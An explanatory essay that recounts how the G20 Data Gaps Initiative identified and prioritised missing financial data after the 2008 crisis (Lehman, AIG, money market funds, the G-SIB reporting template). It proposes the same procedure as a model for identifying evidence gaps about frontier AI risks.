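# The G20 Data Gaps Initiative as a model for finding missing evidence on frontier AI risk

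## What authorities could not see in 2008, and why the case is compared with AI

The Data Gaps Initiative (DGI) is a G20 programme to identify and fill gaps in economic and financial data. It came out of the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when governments had to decide within days whether to rescue large financial firms, often without knowing who would lose money if they did nothing. In April 2009 a G20 working group asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to find out what information had been missing. Their staffs responded that October with *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), which made 20 recommendations. According to the FSB's *Addressing Data Gaps*, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the recommendations, and the first of the initiative's three phases followed.

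A data gap here is information that authorities need to answer a policy question but do not have in usable form. Perhaps nobody collects it, figures from different countries do not match, it arrives too late, or whoever holds it does not share it. The IMF and FSB staffs gave an example from emerging markets, where some small and medium-sized exporters had taken on currency risk through derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). They had booked these contracts abroad, and authorities in their home countries did not know about them.

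The G20 is a forum of leading industrial and emerging market economies and has no statistical staff. Nearly every country belongs to the IMF, which monitors its members' economies, lends to governments in difficulty and sets many of the standards countries use to compile statistics. The G20 created the FSB in 2009 out of an older forum. The FSB brings finance ministries, central banks and regulators together to coordinate financial rules, but it cannot compel any of them. Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which has long collected data on cross-border lending.

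### Basic terms

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole stops working. For example, one bank fails, depositors at sound banks panic and withdraw their money, and soon nobody can borrow. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in its *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) that the term has no single definition. It used to refer to the risk that one large institution's failure would bring down others, and since 2008 it has also covered the risk of any event that affects the financial system broadly.

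Interconnectedness is the network of claims and funding ties through which one institution's failure harms others. Suppose bank A has lent to bank B, and B has lent heavily to fund C. If C collapses and causes B to fail, A loses money because of a fund it has never dealt with and may never have heard of.

A bank has a large exposure when one counterparty (the other side of a loan or contract) owes it so much, relative to its capital, that a default could endanger the bank. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank with $10 billion of capital and a $4 billion loan to one shipping company could lose two-fifths of its capital if that company defaulted.

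Shadow banking, which officials now call non-bank financial intermediation, is the provision of credit outside regular banks. A money market fund, for example, takes cash from savers and companies, lets them withdraw it at short notice, and lends it for short periods, much as a bank would. In 2009, the IMF and FSB staffs defined shadow banking broadly to include the repo market, where firms borrow cash for short periods against securities, and products such as securities backed by bundles of loans.

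### September 2008

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts at the time of filing. To work out who would lose money, and how much, an outsider would have needed to know which subsidiary each counterparty had traded with, which contracts ran in its favour and which against, and how much collateral (assets handed over as security) it already held. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals most closely with Wall Street, was the public body most likely to have this information. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress appointed to explain the crisis, found that the New York Fed was still seeking information on these exposures a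 month before the collapse.

The answer took years to work out, even with access to Lehman's books. Creditors filed about $1.2 trillion of claims, while an early estimate of the allowable claims was $362 billion. Fleming and Sarkar report that large institutional counterparties needed several years just to terminate their derivatives contracts, before any final settlement. Some of that delay came from legal disputes, which more reporting beforehand would not have prevented. Even so, it suggests how hard it was for officials to find the answer in one weekend.

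Other banks were not much better able to judge Lehman's condition. The bankers who gathered at the New York Fed that weekend did not believe the value Lehman put on its real estate, and its solvency depended on that value. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bankruptcy of Lehman*, JP Morgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was later asked whether Lehman had been solvent and said that he did not know and still could not answer.

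The authorities did have some information about Lehman's counterparties, though. A chronology from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) shows a New York Fed monitor reporting in June 2008 that the French bank Natixis was ending all its activity with Lehman. The monitor also reported that Citigroup planned to cut its clearing and settlement lines to the firm from about $20 billion to between $10 billion and $12 billion. At some point the New York Fed also had a list of Lehman's largest derivatives counterparties. Its *Derivatives* ranks the top 25, including Italy's finance ministry and Norway's central bank. This list was useful but fell far short of a map of the 900,000 contracts.

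Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner for Lehman, put more of the blame on the supervisors. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), he described the case to a committee of Congress as the largest bankruptcy proceeding ever filed. According to Courthouse News, he also told the committee that regulators "failed to ask the right questions". He thought better communication between the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, would have alerted regulators to the danger earlier.

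In the case of American International Group (AIG), an insurer with customers in more than 130 countries, authorities could not see who had sold credit protection to whom. One of AIG's units had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a periodic fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a specified event occurs, typically a default. AIG's swaps guaranteed the value of securities backed by pools of bonds and loans, many of them tied to American mortgages. As those securities lost value, AIG had to give its counterparties more collateral, and a downgrade of its own credit rating increased the amount it owed them. According to GAO, the downgrades of 15 September left AIG needing another $20 billion. The next day the Federal Reserve authorised a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government eventually made $182.3 billion available.

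Swaps of this kind are hard to monitor one firm at a time. A bank that has bought protection looks safe on its own books because another company will cover the loss. A supervisor could notice that many banks were relying on the same company only by comparing their books. The IMF and FSB staffs wrote that limited statistics on these swaps had hidden an important channel through which risk moved around the financial system. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that policy makers had thought risk was spread out when it was concentrated.

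Some of what the Federal Reserve lacked, other public bodies already knew. AIG's insurance companies answered to state regulators, and the group as a whole answered to a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Federal Reserve did not supervise AIG directly. GAO reconstructed what happened to the information:

- In autumn 2007 the lead state regulator for AIG's life insurers found losses in a programme that lent out the insurers' securities for cash and invested the cash in mortgage securities. That November it privately told the Office of Thrift Supervision that the unrealised losses had reached an estimated $1 billion.
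- The Office of Thrift Supervision had begun to worry about something else, namely how AIG valued the securities behind its swaps. According to the state regulator, it did not pass this worry on.
- Neither of them communicated with the Federal Reserve about AIG's problems before the summer of 2008. New York Fed staff followed the company through public information, and in February 2008 wrote a memo that noted its losses on swaps.
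- In late May New York Fed staff planned a meeting with the Office of Thrift Supervision about the swaps. The two sides first met on 11 August, five weeks before the rescue.

So AIG's case involved a failure to pass on information at least as much as a lack of it. AIG executives disputed part of this account, telling GAO that the company had thoroughly disclosed the problems in its securities lending by the third quarter of 2007. Yet it is unclear whether AIG understood its own position. One official told GAO that AIG knew its cash needs at the corporate level but not those of its subsidiaries, including the unit that sold the swaps, so even a regulator with full access to headquarters might have gotten the wrong figure for the company's cash needs.

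Investors in the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, expected always to get back a dollar for each one-dollar share. Crane Data, a publisher that tracks such funds, quoted a news story that put the fund's size on 31 May 2008 at $64.85 billion, including some $785 million of Lehman's debt, or about 1.2 per cent of the fund. ThinkAdvisor's *Original Money Market Fund Breaks the Buck* (2008) reported that on 16 September the managers valued the Lehman debt at zero and cut the share price to 97 cents. By then the fund had reportedly shrunk to about $23 billion, so the same debt made up about 3.4 per cent of it, which roughly accounts for the missing three cents. Investors who left early at full price had pushed the loss onto those who stayed, and this gives investors in such a fund a reason to withdraw before others do.

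Investors in other funds began withdrawing their money too. Fund managers sold assets to meet the withdrawals, which pushed prices down and gave the remaining investors a reason to withdraw. *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) traces this cycle in detail. The most exposed funds, which lend mainly to private firms, had held $2.18 trillion a few days earlier. As investors withdrew cash, the managers of these funds cut back lending to companies and financial institutions, and the run seems to have slowed only when the government stepped in on 19 September. The former president of the New York Fed told GAO that the run had severely disrupted the market for commercial paper (short-term corporate IOUs), which many financial firms needed for funding.

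This case is a weaker example of hidden information than Lehman or AIG, because anyone who read the filings could learn that the fund owned Lehman debt. It was harder to see which borrowers depended on money funds. To see that, an authority needs current holdings for every fund, from which it can calculate the share of each borrower's short-term funding that comes from money funds. Even afterwards, McCabe, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had to take the funds' holdings of particular securities from quarterly filings and supplement them with confidential SEC records. The IMF and FSB staffs included the wider problem in their list of gaps, noting that authorities had too little information on large institutions that all relied on the same funding markets.

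### How much the missing data mattered

The IMF and FSB staffs wrote that the crisis exposed a serious lack of information about weak points in the financial sector, though it "was not the result of a lack of proper economic and financial statistics". They said some of these gaps changed how the crisis unfolded, because events caught markets and policy makers unprepared in the areas that existing sources covered badly. The areas they named were complex instruments, vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets, and links across borders. Some useful figures, including those on banks' cross-border exposures, existed but came out only after a long delay.

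John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, put more of the blame on the data gaps. He told a conference in July 2009 that they had played an important role in the collective failure to recognise the build-up of risk, according to the IMF magazine article *IMF Works to Plug Data Gaps Exposed by Crisis* (Ramirez-Djumena, 2009). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, by contrast, called the crisis avoidable and listed warning signs that had been in plain view, such as the explosion in risky mortgage lending. It also rejected the idea that regulators had lacked power, saying that the Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgages and the SEC could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital.

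These positions can be reconciled. Bad lending was visible for years, and authorities mostly let it continue. They could not see who would bear the losses when the loans went bad, which is what they needed to know in September 2008. On this reading, better data would have helped more with the rescue than with prevention, though a clearer view of AIG's position in 2007 might have helped with both.

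### The comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. The counterpart of a data gap is an evidence gap, a question about capabilities, risks or safeguards that the available evidence cannot settle. For example, there would be an evidence gap if the published tests were too few or too easy to show whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined user from getting its help with a cyberattack.

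The 2008 crisis is compared with frontier AI because in both cases a few private firms hold the evidence on a risk that extends to people outside them. Lehman held the records of its contracts, but its failure caused losses for people across the world who had never seen those records. An AI developer holds the results of its internal tests, the records of how it trained a model and the logs of how people use it. If the model causes serious harm, much of that harm will fall on people outside the company.

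The other similarity is that outsiders may not know what to ask for. In 2009, IMF and FSB staff admitted that, on some points, experts had yet to agree on which data they needed to monitor financial-sector risk. The staff also recommended drafting a common international template on which the most important global institutions would report their exposures. According to Ramirez-Djumena, José Viñals, who ran the IMF's capital markets department, told the July 2009 conference that financial stability had a less settled definition than price stability and less developed models for analysing it. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a new AI model is dangerous can request the test results it has heard of, but the developer may have run other tests or noticed behaviour that nobody outside has a name for yet.

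In finance, the G20 started from the questions that authorities had been unable to answer, listed the missing data, and assigned named bodies to fill the gaps, with yearly reports on progress. The same procedure for AI would start from the questions about frontier models that governments cannot answer now and end with developers reporting the evidence in a common form.

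## How the missing data were identified and ranked

In spring 2009, the G20 working group asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, "to explore gaps and provide appropriate proposals for strengthening data collection" before the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors next met, according to IMF and FSB staff. The request didn't specify any market, institution or statistic. Staff at the two bodies had roughly seven months to decide what counted as a gap and which gaps mattered most.

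In *Addressing Information Gaps* (March 2009), IMF staff members Johnston, Psalida, De Imus and colleagues had already called for more detailed disclosure of the exposures of large, complex institutions and clearer disclosure of complex structured products (securities built from pools of loans or other assets). They also wanted more transparency in privately traded derivatives and indicators that give earlier warning. All four proposals reappear in the list that went to the G20 that autumn, so the consultation in between partly confirmed what IMF staff already thought.

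### The users' conference

The IMF and FSB held their main consultation, which they called a users' conference, at the IMF's headquarters in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2009. In official statistics, users are the people who analyse and act on the figures that statisticians compile. The users at this conference were mostly financial stability analysts, who look for weaknesses that could bring down a financial system.

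The participant list in the IMF's *Users Conference on the Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) covers 24 countries and territories. Nearly all the national delegates came from central banks, finance ministries and supervisory agencies. Statisticians also attended, but from international bodies such as the IMF's own statistics department, the European Central Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The list includes no national statistical offices or private firms. It also omits the Office of Thrift Supervision and the American state insurance regulators, which had information about AIG that the Federal Reserve lacked. The participants were therefore better placed to identify what central banks lacked than what other agencies had failed to pass on.

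The organisers built the sessions around questions, such as what data would give a better picture of the health of systemically important institutions, and which markets had too little information about prices, volumes and exposures.

Starting with users mattered because statisticians tend to judge a series by whether it is complete, consistent and in line with the international manual, while analysts want to know which bank is about to fail. According to the IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference*, participants warned that aggregate figures could hide vulnerabilities, and asked for finer detail. For example, ten banks can have an average capital ratio of 8 per cent, which looks fine, when nine of them stand at 8.8 per cent and the tenth is nearly insolvent at 0.8 per cent.

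Participants also pointed out that some analysis has to treat a financial conglomerate as a single unit. Traditional economic statistics go by residence, so they count the London subsidiary of a German bank as part of the British economy. This makes sense for measuring Britain's output, but it is much less helpful for judging whether the whole group can survive, which requires adding the subsidiaries together. One proposal at the conference was for an international agency to compile data on the largest institutions, perhaps the top 50.

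Some of the information users wanted already existed. Adelheid Burgi-Schmelz, who ran the IMF's statistics department, told the conference that official suppliers had held important data that users did not know about, Ramirez-Djumena reported. Producers working alone would probably have missed this gap in users' knowledge, because they knew where their own figures were.

Users who are asked what data are missing have little reason to limit their requests, because they do not bear most of the cost of collection. The participants recognised this and said that gaps should be ranked by cost and benefit. As a cheap early step, they also suggested releasing figures that many central banks already had on the volume of lending between banks.

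### The twenty recommendations

The IMF and FSB staffs delivered their report on 29 October 2009. Recommendation 1 called for the staffs to present a plan and timetable by June 2010, then report progress once a year. The staffs grouped the other 19 recommendations under four headings.

Recommendations 2 to 7, under the heading "Monitoring risk in the financial sector", were meant to show where risk was building up before it turned into losses. In recommendation 2, the staffs asked the IMF to get more countries to publish financial soundness indicators, which are ratios such as bad loans to total loans. When the IMF began publishing these regularly in July 2009, it had figures for 45 economies, only 14 of them G20 members. Recommendation 3 concerned tail risk, the risk of unlikely but very large losses. In recommendation 6, the staffs asked securities regulators to look again at what sellers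 of complex structured products must disclose.

Recommendations 8 to 14, on "International network connections", were meant to let authorities follow losses and funding across borders. They included a common reporting template for the largest institutions and a possible one for large non-banks. The staffs also encouraged every G20 economy to join two existing surveys, the BIS's on banks' cross-border positions and the IMF's on holdings of foreign shares and bonds. Recommendation 13 addressed companies that borrow through offshore entities. In some countries, policy makers learned of these loans only when the crisis worsened and the debts returned to the companies' balance sheets.

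Several of these recommendations would also help authorities spot what the staffs called "crowded trades", in which many large institutions hold the same kind of asset or borrow in the same market. Each institution can look safe when a supervisor examines it alone, but if market conditions worsen, they may all have to sell or look for new funding at the same time.

Recommendations 15 to 19 came under "Sectoral and other financial and economic datasets". They were meant to show how a shock would affect a country's households, companies and government, and how the damage might then spread back to the banks. Recommendation 15 called for balance sheets for each sector of the economy, and recommendation 17 for government accounts that could be compared across countries. Recommendation 19 dealt with property prices, which matter to banks because so many loans are secured on property. According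 to an IMF and FSB overview note of April 2010, the BIS held house price indices for only 13 G20 economies and a commercial property index for only one.

The last heading, "Communication of official statistics", has one recommendation. The staffs asked the G20 economies to support the Principal Global Indicators website and to fill the gaps in their national data on it. International agencies had opened the site in April 2009 to put the main figures for G20 economies in one place. The recommendation was a modest response to finding that people did not know which data existed, but it was one of the easiest to carry out.

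### Choosing the priorities

The staffs chose three priorities from among the new projects in the 20 recommendations. They did not rank work that extended existing collections, reasoning that it could simply continue with more urgency.

One task was to measure leverage and maturity mismatch across the whole financial system. Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy assets. A firm that buys $100 of assets with $5 of its own money and $95 of debt loses its entire $5 if the assets fall by 5 per cent. Maturity mismatch arises when a firm borrows for days or weeks and lends for years, so it depends on its lenders to keep renewing their loans. Much of this borrowing and lending took place outside ordinary banks. *Enhancing information on financial stability*, by Burgi-Schmelz, Leone and colleagues, cites a complaint by Hervé Hannoun of the BIS that the crisis had spread worldwide because funding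 markets collapsed, but the existing statistics did not show clearly how institutions funded themselves.

Another priority was information on the links among systemically important institutions, a fairly small number of which had spread losses across many countries. Analysts of global stability needed to see these links, and each national authority needed to know how its own banks and markets were tied to the same institutions. At the July conference, some participants had said they still knew too little about large institutions that operated in their countries but were based abroad.

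The staffs also gave top priority to identifying the cross-border activities of non-bank financial institutions, such as hedge funds and insurers. These firms had become more important in international markets, but the BIS's banking statistics did not show them separately.

The report contains no scores or cost estimates to support this choice. The staffs wrote only that it rested on "the discussions held" and promised to consult on costs later. The users had asked for a ranking by cost and benefit, but they received something closer to the considered opinion of a group made up largely of central bankers. Still, estimating the cost of statistics that nobody had yet defined would have been hard. According to the IMF (2010), officials who met the following April agreed that leverage and financial networks were among the most relevant topics for financial stability, but this is weak confirmation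 because they were working from the same report.

### From recommendations to action plans

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the list on 7 November 2009 in St Andrews, Scotland, and asked for a concrete plan by June 2010. To prepare it, the IMF and FSB called senior officials to the BIS in Basel on 8 and 9 April 2010. This time statisticians and financial stability experts from the G20 and other FSB members discussed how and how soon to carry out the recommendations.

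Participants found it harder to agree once they discussed the work and money that better data would require. The IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the High-Level Conference on Financial Crisis* (2010) records that some did not regard better government finance statistics as a high priority. They thought the existing figures, though imperfect, were probably enough to reveal problems, and full compliance with the IMF's manual would require governments to revise their underlying accounts. The recommendation stayed in place despite these objections. Others wanted a database of complex structured products, but the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which led this work, did not consider one an immediate priority.

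Every recommendation had a lead agency. For instance, the IMF led on soundness indicators and government accounts, the World Bank on a public debt database, and the OECD on figures for the distribution of income and wealth among households. The IMF and FSB staffs then wrote a plan of about two pages for each recommendation, covering recent developments, the current position and the next steps. They finished the plans in May 2010, in time for the ministers' meeting in Busan, South Korea, in early June.

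In their slides for Basel, IMF and FSB staff sorted the recommendations into three classes to work out how much each would require. The classes depended on whether a statistical framework (agreed concepts, definitions and methods) existed and whether anyone was already collecting the data.

- **The framework and the collection both exist.** The work here is to get more countries to report, more often, with less delay and in more detail. One example is the international investment position, a statement of what a country's residents own abroad and owe to foreigners. Just over 100 countries reported one in 2009. In March 2010 the IMF's Executive Board decided that countries subscribing to its data standard must publish the figures quarterly instead of annually, after a four-year transition.
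- **The framework exists, but there is little collection.** Here somebody has to turn a method on paper into regular reporting. The slides put property prices in this class. Countries calculated their house price indices in different ways, so Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, was leading work on a common handbook, with a final draft due in mid-2011. Meanwhile the BIS was asking central banks for permission to publish the series it already held.
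- **The framework still needs development.** Research has to come before any reporting form. System-wide leverage is the clearest case, because leverage does not mean quite the same thing at a bank, a hedge fund and a derivatives dealer, and a total that combined them could mislead.

The plan for leverage and maturity mismatch shows how much research this could involve. The BIS had used its existing banking data to measure maturity mismatches on banks' international balance sheets, and had found that they seemed to build up slowly, which meant authorities could track them. But the data covered only banks' international business, and mostly items on their balance sheets. The IMF planned a conference for late May 2010, where it hoped academics, officials and financial firms would agree on sound measures. If they did, the next steps would be to choose specific measures, identify the data needed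 to calculate them, and decide whether those data were worth the cost of collecting.

A few weeks after Basel, the May report dropped the middle class and kept the other two. Property prices moved up to join the recommendations with a framework and a collection, while tail risk moved down to join those that needed research. The plan for tail risk suggests that it moved down because it had no generally accepted definition, even though an IMF guide already described measures of concentration and dispersion that could pass for a framework. The staffs concluded that agreement on how to measure tail risk should come before any request for more statistics.

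The May report sorted the recommendations as follows, leaving out recommendation 1, which concerned the process.

| Heading | Framework and collection exist | Framework needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the financial sector | 2 Soundness indicators; 5 Credit default swaps; 7 Securities | 3 Tail risk and distributions; 4 Leverage and maturity mismatch; 6 Structured products |
| International connections | 10 and 11 Surveys of cross-border banking and investment; 12 International investment position | 8 and 9 Links among systemically important institutions; 13 Companies' cross-border exposures; 14 Large non-banks' cross-border exposures |
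| Domestic economies | 15 Balance sheets by sector; 17 Government accounts; 18 Public debt; 19 Property prices | 16 Distribution of household income, consumption and wealth |
| Communication | 20 Principal Global Indicators website | None |

Eleven recommendations had a framework and eight did not, and most of the highest-priority projects were among the eight. Alfredo Leone of the IMF, a co-chair of the Basel conference, said in his closing remarks that the most challenging gaps were among the most significant and the least understood. The programme's early successes were therefore likely to come from data that authorities wanted less urgently, and simply counting completed recommendations would overstate progress.

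### One gap from question to deadline

In September 2008 authorities could not tell who had sold credit protection to whom, or how much of it depended on AIG. The BIS had published some statistics on credit default swaps since 2005, using half-yearly figures from Switzerland and the G10 group of advanced economies. But these were totals, with little detail about who was on the other side of the contracts.

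In autumn 2008 the Committee on the Global Financial System, a forum of central banks, formed a working group to improve statistics on credit default swaps. (The month was November according to the Financial Stability Forum, but September according to the May 2010 plan.) The group considered adding detail on the type of counterparty and on the borrowers whose default the swaps insured against. In June 2009 the committee approved its proposals. Four months later the IMF and FSB staffs wrote recommendation 5, which asked the committee and the BIS to work further on the coverage of these statistics.

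The May 2010 plan made the BIS the lead agency and divided the work into two steps. Starting with the June 2010 figures, central banks would supply more detail on counterparties, including clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. Starting with the June 2011 figures, they would add the counterparties' locations and more detail on the underlying instruments. The whole change was due by mid-2011.

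These figures would probably not have identified AIG by name. A breakdown by type and location could have shown that banks as a group had bought a great deal of protection from, say, American insurers, which might have led a supervisor to ask which ones. To find a single seller, authorities would have needed data on links between individual institutions. Recommendation 8 covered those data, and the staffs expected it to raise confidentiality and legal problems.

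### Whether such a list can only look backwards

One objection to this method is that a consultation held after a crisis will find the gaps that crisis exposed. The organisers of the July 2009 conference encouraged this by asking participants which gaps had been most relevant in the build-up to the crisis. The resulting list included credit default swaps, securitised loans, property prices and short-term funding. Someone worried about a danger that had played no part in the 2008 crisis would have had trouble getting it onto the agenda.

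The soundness indicators provide a rough test of how serious this problem is. The IMF began work on them in response to the crises of the 1990s, so they too came from a backward-looking exercise. After 2008, IMF staff found that some of the indicators had foreshadowed the new crisis well and others had not, so lessons from one crisis had some value for the next. But although the IMF's Executive Board had endorsed the list of indicators in June 2001, regular publication started only in July 2009, too late to help predict the crisis.

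At least one earlier list, though drawn up in hindsight, had identified a gap that still mattered a decade later. In October 1998 the G22, a temporary group of finance ministries and central banks, recommended work on collecting data on the international exposures of hedge funds and other large investors. Nobody took the idea forward, and IMF and FSB staff had to revive it in 2009 as recommendation 14. This case suggests that slow or absent implementation did at least as much harm as looking backwards to identify gaps.

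Another objection is that much of the list was not new. Central banks had approved the changes to the swap statistics before the users' conference met. The Principal Global Indicators website was already running. In December 2008 the IMF's Executive Board had backed adding financial indicators to its data standard, so its March 2010 decision to include seven soundness indicators on a voluntary basis continued earlier work. The IMF helped write the recommendations and then led the work on several of them, which gave it a reason to list projects it already wanted to pursue.

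The decision to build on existing work was partly deliberate. Participants at the users' conference had wanted to avoid duplication and waste, and extending a reporting system is usually cheaper than replacing it. The IMF and FSB staffs also claimed that their 2009 report had given the existing projects "significant impetus". This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can say how fast the projects would have moved without the G20. The case that the process added something is stronger for projects that had no established framework, such as the bank template and the work on companies' offshore exposures.

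The planners considered the problem of hindsight. They described data gaps as "an inevitable consequence of the ongoing development of markets and institutions", and wrote that the collection of statistics must remain adaptable as markets change. In the plan for tail risk, they asked for definitions flexible enough to capture new risks. They also proposed extending the accounts of money flows between sectors to financial firms outside regulation. If an unfamiliar kind of lender then grew quickly, even one offering a product that did not exist in 2008, it would show up in the totals and authorities could look at it more closely.

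The initiative was weaker on procedures for finding new gaps. Recommendation 1 required the staffs to report every year on the gaps they had already found, but none of the 20 recommendations required anyone to search the whole financial system again. The officials in Basel warned that data collection might lag behind the markets. Later phases of the initiative brought new lists, but in 2010 the intention to adapt had no date or lead agency.

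## How a gap became a reporting template for the largest banks

In 2009, the IMF and FSB staffs recommended a common reporting template for the largest financial institutions and wanted a draft by the end of 2010. The FSB gave the job to a working group under Aerdt Houben, director of financial stability at the Dutch central bank. In October 2011, the FSB published the group's proposals for public comment in *Understanding Financial Linkages*. The proposals covered global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would threaten the international financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, expected to start with 28 of them.

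The working group designed the template around four questions:

1. Which gaps in information about the largest banks' links and shared exposures had shown up before and during the crisis?
2. Was there a compelling case for collecting other data, even though the crisis had not shown them to be missing?
3. How might better data improve policy on financial stability?
4. How could the authorities keep the extra cost down by building on what they already collected?

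The organisers of the 2009 users' conference had asked mainly about the build-up to the crisis. The group also asked about gaps that the crisis had not exposed, but most of its evidence still came from recent events. The group sorted that evidence into five areas of risk.

Concentration risk is the danger that banks have invested too heavily in the same assets. Before the crisis, official statistics were too coarse to show how much the largest banks had invested in complex structured products. Market risk is the danger that prices will fall, and authorities had no data on how much this would hurt the banks' profits and balance sheets. Funding risk is the danger that a bank's lenders will stop renewing their loans. Contagion risk is the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others.

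The fifth area, sovereign risk, is the danger that a government cannot pay its debts. Its inclusion reflected the events of 2010 and 2011 more than those of 2008. Governments had strained their finances by rescuing banks, and investors then worried about banks that held those governments' bonds. European authorities had to launch a special exercise to collect and publish figures on these holdings. Within two years of the original list, the planners had added a danger that had only just appeared.

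The consultation paper also gave ten example questions that the template should help authorities answer. One was whether G-SIBs were increasingly exposed to the same debtor, as they had been to AIG or Lehman Brothers. Another was which G-SIBs would suffer most from a run on money market funds, and a third was whether large banks were together building up commercial property loans in particular countries. Authorities need the names of counterparties to answer the first question, but they can answer the third without names if every bank uses the same categories.

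The FSB admitted that nobody can know whether policy would have been different if the data had existed, but said the lack of data had severely limited the authorities' ability to act together in time.

### Four kinds of data

Institution-to-institution data show a bank's positions with named counterparties. Under the 2011 proposal, each G-SIB would report its 50 largest credit exposures, divided into eight types of instrument such as loans, repo and derivatives. It would also report the 50 lenders it depended on most. The figures would cover the whole group worldwide, because the parent company bears the losses of its subsidiaries wherever they are.

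Institution-to-aggregate data show a bank's total positions by country, sector, instrument or currency, and when its loans and debts fall due. They can reveal the crowded trades that worried the planners in 2009, such as 20 banks each lending a moderate amount to Spanish property developers.

The more of these categories a form combines, the more questions authorities can answer with it and the bigger it gets. The FSB considered combining all five for the 30 most important financial systems. With 12 sectors, 10 instruments, 7 currencies and 5 maturity bands, that meant 126,000 cells per bank for each measure of exposure. The alternative was two smaller tables, one for country, sector and instrument and the other for instrument, currency and maturity, with at most 3,950 cells between them. From these, an authority could see a bank's property loans to Spanish companies and, separately, its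 short-term property loans in dollars, but not how many of the loans to Spanish companies were short-term and in dollars.

In *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation* (2016), Joseph Tracy of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who chaired the later work on the template, pointed out another advantage of reporting a full balance sheet. The bank has to put every instrument somewhere. If it starts trading something that fits no existing category, the leftover category grows, and a supervisor can ask why. This is a fairly weak defence against unfamiliar risks, since someone has to notice the change and follow it up, but it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the product.

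Structural data describe the bank itself, including its role in services such as payments, its capital and bad loans, and a map of the legal entities in the group. Such a map would have been useful in the case of Lehman. The template's measures of systemic importance come from the Basel Committee, which collects them every year. The BIS publishes values for each bank in the main sample going back to 2013.

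The last kind of data would arrive only when authorities asked for it. Some requests would follow a form agreed in advance, with a provisional notice period of five days. For example, authorities might ask for monthly instead of quarterly figures during a panic. Others would be ad hoc, for questions nobody had foreseen.

The FSB adapted a procedure for ad hoc requests from the European Central Bank. An authority first checks that the data do not already exist. Experts then draft a form, other authorities review it, and a few large banks test it. After the collection, the authorities examine what went wrong and decide whether to make the new data part of regular reporting. This gave the template a defined process for creating a permanent statistic in response to a new concern, which the 20 recommendations of 2009 had lacked.

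### Why totals are not enough

Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each have capital of 6. Each has lent the others a total of 10 and borrowed a total of 10 from them. When a bank fails, its lenders lose 80 per cent of what it owes them.

In the first version, the loans form a ring. B has lent 10 to A, C has lent 10 to B, D has lent 10 to C, and A has lent 10 to D. If A fails, B loses 8, which is more than its capital, so B fails too. C then loses 8 on its loan to B and fails, and D loses 8 on its loan to C and fails as well.

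In the second version, each bank lends about 3.3 to each of the other three. If A fails, B, C and D each lose 80 per cent of 3.3, or about 2.7. Each still has about 3.3 of capital, so all three survive. Even if another bank then failed for an unrelated reason, the remaining two would have lost about 5.3 each in total and would still survive.

| | Ring | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's claims on other banks | 10 | 10 |
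| Each bank's debts to other banks | 10 | 10 |
| Each bank's capital | 6 | 6 |
| Largest single claim | 10 | 3.3 |
| Lender's loss when one borrower fails | 8 | 2.7 |
| Banks left after one failure | 0 | 3 |

The first three rows are all that an authority would see from totals, and they are the same in both versions.

In the ring, a supervisor who collected data on large exposures would notice that B had lent A more than B's entire capital. But if the banks came from four countries, D's supervisor might see only D's claim on C, and so would not know that C's survival depended on B, and B's on A. Supervisors were in roughly this position in 2011. According to the FSB, national regulators typically collected data on their own banks' large exposures, but there was a major gap in data on cross-border links between global banks.

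Spreading loans evenly doesn't always make a system safe. If each bank had capital of 2.5 instead of 6, A's failure would bring down the other three at the same time. Authorities therefore need to know who has lent to whom and how much each bank can lose before it fails.

The example also leaves out losses that spread through prices. A failing bank may have to sell its assets cheaply, which lowers the value of the same assets at banks that never lent to it. The FSB considered this kind of contagion equally important and hoped institution-to-aggregate data would provide some information about it.

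### How the template treats large exposures

Under the 2011 proposal, each bank ranks its counterparties and reports the top 50, rather than defining a large exposure as a percentage of its capital. A fixed number is easy to administer, but it can miss a debtor that is important to the system without being very important to any one bank. If 28 banks each had a claim of $500 million on the same insurer, the insurer might not appear in any bank's top 50, even though the claims totaled $14 billion. The FSB therefore asked what it would cost banks to report on ten additional counterparties named by the authorities.

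The size of an exposure also depends on how one measures it. The proposal asked for the amount before and after protection, using this formula:

net exposure = gross exposure − credit hedges − collateral held + excess collateral posted

Suppose bank A has derivatives with bank B worth $12 billion to A, and others worth $4 billion to B. If the law lets them offset these amounts, A's gross exposure is $8 billion. A has bought $1 billion of protection against B's default and holds $5 billion of B's collateral. It has also given B $0.5 billion more collateral than it needed to, which it might not get back. A's net exposure is therefore 8 − 1 − 5 + 0.5, or $2.5 billion. The gross figure is useful too, because the protection works only if its seller can pay. The proposal also included an estimate of how much the exposure might grow, since a derivative's value can change quickly.

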